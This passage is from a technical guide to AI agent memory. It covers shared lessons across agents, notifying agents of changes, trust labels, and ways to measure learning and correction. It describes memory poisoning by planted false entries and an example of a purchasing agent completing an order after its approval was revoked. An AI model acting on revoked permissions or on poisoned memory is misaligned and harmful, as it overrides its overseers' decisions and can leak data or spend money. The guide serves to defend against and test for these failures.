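The sales agent would gain less from this design, because it can't check code to find out whether the vendor limits exports. GitHub also deletes facts that go unused for 28 days. This removes clutter, but a company that copied the rule would lose a good lesson about its annual accounts long before the next year's accounts were due.

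Version history differs between products, and this affects how a company should withdraw a bad lesson. Google Cloud's *Memory revisions* describes a history that lasts 365 days by default and a command that restores an old version directly. But once someone deletes a memory, its history is available for at most 48 hours. A company using that product should therefore mark a bad lesson as withdrawn instead of deleting it.

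### When many agents share one memory

If the finance team's agent can read the sales agent's lessons, one correction fixes both agents' work, and one mistake spoils both. Wang, Unal and colleagues (2026), in *Who Remembers What?*, measured the benefit with five simulated users and seven agents. Their system, MIXUA, gives each lesson one of four audiences: one user working with one agent, one user with any agent, one agent with any user, or everybody. The audience must satisfy

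audience ⊆ (those for whom the lesson is valid) ∩ (those who may see it).

Some of what a system learns applies only to one user, such as a preferred date format, and some concerns everyone, such as a fault in a software library. MIXUA splits each record into private and reusable material and sends each part to a separate writer. The private writer can save only to that user's memory, so privacy doesn't depend on a model labelling its own output correctly.

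| Memory | Gain in tasks passed, in points | Gain on tasks that only other users and agents had tried | Users' preferences followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate for each user and agent | 4.3 | 1.6 | 80% |
| One store for everybody | 13.2 | 12.6 | 15% |
| Four audiences, with regular review | 16.3 | 13.9 | 89% |

Most of the gain in tasks passed came from sharing, while the separate audiences mainly preserved personal preferences. MIXUA still gained 13.1 points when it used about as much text per task as the separate memories, so longer notes don't fully explain the gain. At most 0.02% of checks found a planted private fact where it didn't belong, but 3.6% found one user's preference in another user's memory. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) found that agents sometimes act on other people's preferences, even when most of the space for preferences is reserved for the current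 user.

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) measured the harm when three agents with different roles, one of them a reviewer, shared a memory store containing a revoked fact. Over 810 trials, an average of 1.32 of the three agents acted unsafely. When the store also contained the first agent's decision, agreement with that decision rose from 81.7% to 96.3%, so a reviewer that reads the same memory is a weak safeguard. When the software removed revoked facts from every search, no agent acted unsafely.

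A shared lesson also needs more frequent checks. If m agents use a wrong lesson instead of one, it does m times as much harm each week, so by the earlier formula the best interval between checks shrinks by a factor of √m. If 25 agents share a lesson, the company should check it five times as often as for one agent. The total cost is then five times as high, or a fifth as much per agent. This assumes that a correction reaches all the agents immediately.

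### Who should hear about a change

Telling every agent about every change would fill their inputs with irrelevant notices. *Semantic Fusion* (2026) describes a system that notifies only the agents whose area of work overlaps with the change. Each of them then checks the update for itself. A change to the export lesson would go only to the agents that export orders.

The company should also tell whoever approved the lesson, whoever runs the sales system, and anyone still relying on work that used it. If the lesson is only in doubt, a note to the person who can settle the question is enough.

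Notifying an agent of a change doesn't guarantee that it will act differently. *Beyond Corrected Memory* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that learns its approval has been revoked and completes the order anyway. An agent in the middle of a task may also still have the old lesson in its input after the store has changed. For changes that affect payments or permissions, the software should stop the running task or check the current rule immediately before the agent acts.

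### Planted falsehoods

A memory that accepts outside evidence can also take in false or malicious entries, and researchers have shown that these can mislead agents. *AgentCanary* (2026) found that such entries were a serious threat to most of the models it tested, apparently because agents tend to trust whatever they retrieve. The effect can last long after the session in which the entry was added.

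One defence is to label each entry with its source. In *Utility Under Attack* (2026), the software sets each entry's level of trust according to how the information arrived. A user's own messages rank above web pages, tool results and notes from other agents. Whoever writes an entry can lower its level but can't raise it above their own. A claim from a low-trust source may still be true.

Agents may ignore such labels. In *Manufactured Confidence*, Kwon (2026) tested five models, most of them now old, on decisions about who should have access to a system. The models responded mainly to how confidently a memory was worded and much less to its stated source. Kwon also found that two commercial memory products had rewritten tentative remarks as firm facts. The software itself therefore has to enforce the labels, for example by refusing to let a low-trust entry authorise a payment. The labels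 also have to be hard to alter, but in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that few of the systems they surveyed were reported to protect their records against tampering.

Limits on who can trigger a change also help, such as GitHub's rule about write access or a read-only store. Ding and colleagues add that a shared entry's audience should stay the same or narrow, and should never widen silently.

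The strictest requirements should apply to changes that widen what an agent may do, such as spending more, seeing more data or skipping a check. If someone tricks the sales agent into splitting its exports unnecessarily, the company loses some time, but an agent persuaded that customer lists are public may share them, and the company can't take them back. A named person should approve such a change after checking the evidence, and the agent's own experience should never be enough to justify it.

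### Staying open to correction

These defences can also block accurate corrections. If the vendor's email announcing that the export limit is gone arrives through a low-trust channel, a system that ignores such messages will keep its outdated lesson.

In Kwon's experiments, telling the models to distrust their memory stopped them from granting access wrongly, but they referred every decision to a person even when the memory was correct. Once they could compare the memory with a separate staff directory, the three models tested granted and refused access correctly without referring anything. The directory was always right in this test, which a real one wouldn't be.

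A system can take a report seriously but wait for independent confirmation before trusting it. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a rule has changed. A message announcing the change arrives 90% of the time when the rule has changed and, because of mistakes and lies, 1% of the time when it hasn't. One message raises the probability of a change to about 48%. A second message through an independent channel with the same error rates raises it to about 99%. If both messages come from the same sender, the second may add nothing.

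Meanwhile, the agent can take any step that is safe whether or not the report is true:

| Report | What the agent may do at once | What needs independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| The export limit has gone | Try one long export | Withdrawing the lesson |
| A supplier has new bank details | Hold the next payment | Paying the new account |
| Small refunds no longer need approval | Ask the finance team | Paying refunds without approval |

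For the export, the trial itself confirms the correction, so the change takes minutes. For the bank details, somebody should phone the supplier on a number the company already had, because the sender of a false message could also have supplied a false number. If the report is a lie, holding a payment as a precaution may leave the supplier short of money. Each hold should therefore have an end date and a person responsible for settling the question before then.

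## Measuring whether the system learns and corrects itself

The safeguards described so far don't show whether a company's agent works better with a memory. Comparing this year's reports with last year's won't show this either, because the model, the tasks and the sales system may all have changed. The best control is a copy of the agent that does the same tasks but loses its memory before each one. Both agents should have the same model, instructions, tools and documentation, so that they differ only in what one of them has kept from earlier tasks.

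Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, points out that an agent can complete 95% of its tasks without getting any better at them. In addition to the success rate, he suggests tracking cost and how often a person has to step in as familiar tasks recur.

### Gain and regression

An average can hide large changes in both directions, so Lee and colleagues report two rates. They run the agent three times on each task without memory and call the majority result for task i B_i, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. M_it is the result with memory in trial t. Then

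gain = P(M_it = 1 | B_i = 0)

regression = P(M_it = 0 | B_i = 1).

Gain is the share of the tasks an agent fails without memory that it solves with memory. Regression is the share of the tasks it solves without memory that it fails with memory.

Suppose the agent solves 80 of 100 tasks without memory. With memory, a gain of 35% means it solves 7 of the 20 tasks it had failed, and a regression of 10% means it fails 8 of the 80 it had solved. The total falls by one, to 79, although the results of 15 tasks have changed.

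If p is the share of tasks solved without memory, the net change is

(1 − p) × gain − p × regression.

If memory fixes 35% of the tasks an agent would otherwise fail, an agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks without memory breaks even when memory makes it fail 8.75% of the tasks it would otherwise get right. For an agent that succeeds on 95%, the break-even point is only 1.8%, because it has fewer failures to fix and more successes that memory could break.

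Real results can look much like the example. On 210 AppWorld tasks, the memory method ExpeL gained an average of 21.0 tasks per trial and lost 20.3. Percentages can also make small gains look large. WikiTrace, Lee and colleagues' system of lessons linked to records, gained 39% of the customer service tasks that the agent had failed without memory, but there were only six of those, so the gain was 2.3 tasks per trial.

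### The rerun baseline

Some tasks will switch between passing and failing even if the agent hasn't changed. An agent that succeeds at a task 90% of the time will probably pass all three reference runs, then fail about one in ten later runs.

To measure this, Lee and colleagues ran the agent three more times without memory and scored those runs against the same B_i, which gave the 9.7% "regression" mentioned earlier. The rates with WikiTrace and with its lessons alone were both lower, so memory seems to have made the agent steadier, but only WikiTrace's 95% interval was entirely below the range for reruns.

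The rerun baseline can reverse a conclusion. In the example above, if the agent without memory were rerun with 9.7% regression, it would lose 7.8 of the 80 solved tasks. If it also solved 3 of the 20 failed tasks by luck, it would score 75.2, compared with 79 with memory. Memory would then show a gain of nearly four tasks. The original comparison showed a loss of one because it used the majority of three runs as the baseline, which is a higher standard than one ordinary run.

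### Repeating the whole learning process

A learning agent's results vary even more between runs, because a chance event on an early task can change the memory it uses for all the later ones. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, using two memory methods and three benchmarks of web-browsing tasks. Agent Workflow Memory stores procedures from successful tasks, and ReasoningBank stores advice from successes and failures. The agent ran on GPT-5-mini, and both methods received the true outcome of each task, so generous self-grading can't explain the results.

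The researchers ran each method three times on the same tasks in the same order. The spread between runs was larger than for the agent without memory in 17 of 24 comparisons, smaller in five and the same in two. On WebArena's GitLab tasks, the gap between the best and worst runs was 4.4 percentage points without memory and 7.8 with ReasoningBank. The largest gap on WebArena was 10.4 points, on a group of only 48 tasks. Three runs give a rough estimate of spread, and both methods are compared with the same baseline runs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

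In one example of how the runs diverge, a map website failed to load and the agent estimated the distance with the Haversine formula, which gives the shortest distance over the surface of a sphere and ignores roads. The estimate was sometimes close enough to count as correct, so the method entered memory. The earlier this happened in a run, the more often the agent used it on later tasks.

Task order mattered even more. WebArena's standard order starts with easy tasks. The agent without memory succeeded on about 75% of these, but its success rate fell below 40% after about 150 tasks. In this order, the agent's success rate was 1.5 points higher with ReasoningBank than without memory, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.23). In shuffled orders, it was 4.5 points lower with ReasoningBank. In one shuffled order, the agent succeeded on 54.8% of tasks without memory, 49.8% with ReasoningBank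 and 49.1% with Agent Workflow Memory.

Part of the problem was that the model writing the lessons had no information that the agent was limited to a browser, so it recommended programming interfaces the agent couldn't reach. Adding such limits to the model's input, along with the scoring rules and any failed clicks, recovered 31% of the loss from shuffling. The agent still did worse than without memory.

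These results come from a small model and two methods, but they affect how anyone should test a memory system. The tasks within one learning run share a memory, so an evaluator can't treat them as independent and has to repeat the whole run. If the standard deviation between runs is s₁ without memory and s₂ with it, measuring the difference to within m points, with 95% confidence, takes about

n = 1.96² × (s₁² + s₂²) / m²

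runs of each kind. On the GitLab tasks, s₁ was 2.0 and s₂ was 3.3, so measuring a difference to within 1.5 points would take about 26 runs of each. Three runs are enough to find a large effect or a serious fault, but not to rank two similar systems.

Testing on more tasks also helps, because a ranking based on a small test can reverse on a larger one. In *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference* (2026), one setup outscored another 0.704 to 0.614 on 50 questions but trailed it 0.622 to 0.646 on 100.

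### When learning shows up as lower cost

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) introduces a benchmark built around the memory-wiped control. The agent solves coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI, each following one of 25 rules. Each rule comes up eight times, sometimes after a long gap and always with a new grid, so the agent can reuse the rule but not an old answer.

For each puzzle, the agent can ask for worked examples or submit answers, and it learns only whether an answer is right. Each example and each wrong answer costs 1, and failing the puzzle costs 16, the full budget. Let U be the average share of the budget the agent uses, U₀ the share it uses when the software wipes its memory before every puzzle, and U* the share it would use with a perfect memory, which pays only the first time it meets each rule. The share learned is

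L = (U₀ − U) / (U₀ − U*).

Suppose the wiped agent uses 32% of the budget, the real agent uses 25%, and an agent with perfect memory would use 4%. Then L = (32 − 25) / (32 − 4) = 7/28, or 25%. After the 200 puzzles, the researchers freeze the memory and test the agent on new grids for the old rules and on rules it has never seen. On these tests, the share saved is (U₀ − U) / U₀.

The agents saved the following shares on new grids for familiar rules:

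| What the agent kept | Qwen3.5-9B | GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | 12% |
| Its own notes, with expert guidance | 3% | 74% |
| The examples it had paid for, replayed automatically | 37% | 44% |
| Those examples and a program for each rule | 65% | 81% |
| Retrained weights | 57% | not tested |

(The paper's results table gives 12% for GLM's own notes, while its text gives 25% over three runs.)

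Without guidance, both models' notes did worse than saving the examples, so an evaluator should include a simple store of old records as a second control. GLM solved nearly every puzzle, so its success rate alone would not have shown how little work its notes saved. It had written down a rule for every puzzle type, but the software showed it only six notes, which it chose before knowing which puzzle was next. As a result, GLM saw the right rule on only 40 of the 154 occasions when a puzzle type came back.

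The expert guidance told the agent to write a program for each rule, check it against the examples and reuse it. With this guidance, three agent systems running on GPT-6 Luna saved 62% to 72%, so they could store useful lessons but didn't do so without the guidance.

On unfamiliar rules, none of the systems that kept notes or programs saved a measurable amount. Training Qwen to imitate GLM's replies saved 29%, and about 40% when it learned from two or four users at once. Untrained Qwen solved 18 of 100 new puzzles inside the agent software but 31 in a simpler setup, so some of the saving came from learning to use the software. After training, Qwen solved 47 to 52 inside the software, more than the untrained model solved in either setup, so it had also become better at the puzzles. This supports storing general ways of working in the weights, but the training required a stronger model as a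 teacher.

Lenton and colleagues tested mostly small models on the easiest of their three sets of puzzles. One of the systems, prime-agent, also ran without its built-in skills because they failed to load, which may have hurt its performance.

### Anthropic's tests of memory

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) reports more favourable results. In one test, Claude answers a series of questions about a database, starting a new session for each and keeping only its files. A Korean account of the research, Park's *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026), gives average scores of 0.838 with memory and 0.655 without for Claude Opus 5.5, and 0.833 and 0.644 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

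The models were stronger than those in most of the Continual-ARC tests, but they also got much better feedback. Claude received the correct solution after every answer, whereas the puzzle-solving agents were told only whether they were right. Few office agents get a correct solution after each task, so a company should test its agent with the feedback the agent will get in use. Scores also depend on the instructions. Lorica reports that more explicit instructions raised an older model's score from 0.364 to 0.641 in one of Anthropic's experiments.

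In another Anthropic test, Claude played the video game *Pokémon Red* with one wrong note in its memory. The player has to cross a cave from west to east, but Claude had recorded that a building at the western entrance was on the eastern side, so on leaving the building it believed it had already crossed. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), Claude fell off the same ledge three times in the run with this note and never reached the next city. Anthropic then had the model compare the same notes with the session log. The model found and corrected the error, and in the run with the corrected notes it reached the city in just under 2,000 steps.

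A good way to test a correction is to start two runs from the same notes and correct only one run. But Anthropic describes only one such pair, so the result shows that correction can work but not how often it does.

### Four measures of correction

Most benchmarks measure whether memory improves results, and few measure what happens after a lesson turns out to be wrong. An evaluator should report at least four things:

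| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Recurrence | Corrected mistakes that return, divided by all corrected mistakes |
| Time in use | Relevant tasks from the first available evidence against a wrong lesson until the agent stops using it |
| Wrongful withdrawal | Right lessons withdrawn, divided by all right lessons tested |
| Rework | Steps repeated to repair the damage, divided by all steps in the original work |

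Evaluations have to report these measures together, because a system can do well on one by doing badly on another. A system that deletes its whole memory after each error removes every wrong lesson but also every right one. In Wang and colleagues' tests, rollback repair repeated only 12.3% of the original steps, but its repairs lasted less often than those of the version that repeated 75.5%.

Recurrence also needs a baseline, because errors can return even after the faulty memory is gone. In the same tests, 19.7% of the answers corrected by erasing the entire memory were wrong again on the next run. Recurrence also depends on the type of fault. When the fault was an outdated memory, the error returned after rollback repair in 78.1% of cases.

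When measuring how long wrong lessons stay in use, an evaluator should include the ones the agent is still using when the test ends. Leaving them out makes the time look too short. Suppose an evaluator tests ten wrong lessons over 40 tasks. The agent drops four of them, after 3, 5, 8 and 12 tasks, and is still using the other six at the end. The average for the four is 7 tasks, but the median for all ten is more than 40.

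### Planting false lessons in a test copy

In live work, nobody knows which lessons are false, so the evaluator has to plant false ones. The evaluator needs a copy of the agent's memory and a test version of the systems the agent uses, so that the planted lessons can't affect real customers or enter the real memory.

*MemDoctor* (2026) shows how planted errors can reveal whether a system corrects itself. The study planted errors in the memory of a model that answers questions about long conversations with images. Distorted facts raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points compared with harmless edits, and 80% of them were still in memory at the end of the conversation. In two thirds of these cases, the model found nothing wrong when it looked for the cause of the failure without feedback.

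An evaluator could set up three versions of the export lesson:

- A false lesson. The test server fails on one Monday and the agent draws its own conclusion. The server log becomes available four weeks later.
- A stale lesson. The system has a real 30-day limit for ten weeks, and then the evaluator removes it without an announcement.
- A right lesson. The limit stays in place, but the evaluator lifts it for one day.

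The agent should drop the lesson in the first two cases and keep it in the third. Letting the agent write the lessons itself takes longer than inserting them, but agents can behave quite differently when researchers have written their histories. The evaluator also needs a copy of the agent without the planted lessons and one with its memory wiped. The wiped copy is especially useful after a change. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while an agent without memory scored 0.31.

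After the agent drops a lesson, the test should continue for at least ten more relevant tasks and include a round of summarising old records, which can bring the lesson back. The evaluator should check whether the agent still splits its exports, because a search for the old wording would miss a paraphrased version of the lesson.

Suppose the evaluator plants 20 wrong lessons and 20 right ones. The agent drops 14 of the wrong ones, and 3 of those 14 return, so recurrence is 21%. It also drops 2 of the right ones, so wrongful withdrawal is 10%. Even if the agent had dropped all 20 wrong lessons and none had returned, the true recurrence rate could be as high as about 14%, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance (0.86^20) that none of the 20 would return.

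Planted lessons can't show how many false lessons the real memory contains. *ConsistencyGate* (2026), for example, tests admission checks on sets in which half the facts are false, and reports the share of admitted facts that are false. If a check admits 90% of true facts and 20% of false ones, 18% of the facts it admits from such a set would be false, but only 2.4% would be if one fact in ten were false. To estimate the real share, the company should have a person check a random sample of lessons from the real memory against outside evidence.

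### A checklist for an evaluator

1. Run the same agent on the same tasks with its memory wiped before each one.
2. Add a second control that simply retrieves similar old records.
3. Score the work by its actual results, not by the agent's report.
4. Rerun the wiped agent to find out how many tasks change hands by chance.
5. Report gain and regression as numbers of tasks as well as percentages.
6. Repeat the whole learning run at least three times, and try at least two shuffled task orders.
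7. Give the agent only the feedback it will have in real work.
8. Test new versions of familiar tasks separately from unfamiliar ones.
9. Count model calls, waiting time and human help, including the work of maintaining the memory.
10. Check whether the right lessons reach the agent and whether it follows them.
11. Change a rule in the test system without telling the agent, and compare it with the wiped agent again.
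12. Plant false, stale and right lessons, and report all four measures of correction together.
13. Withdraw one lesson and check whether the logs lead to everything the agent built on it.
14. Decide before the test which results would lead the company to switch the memory off.
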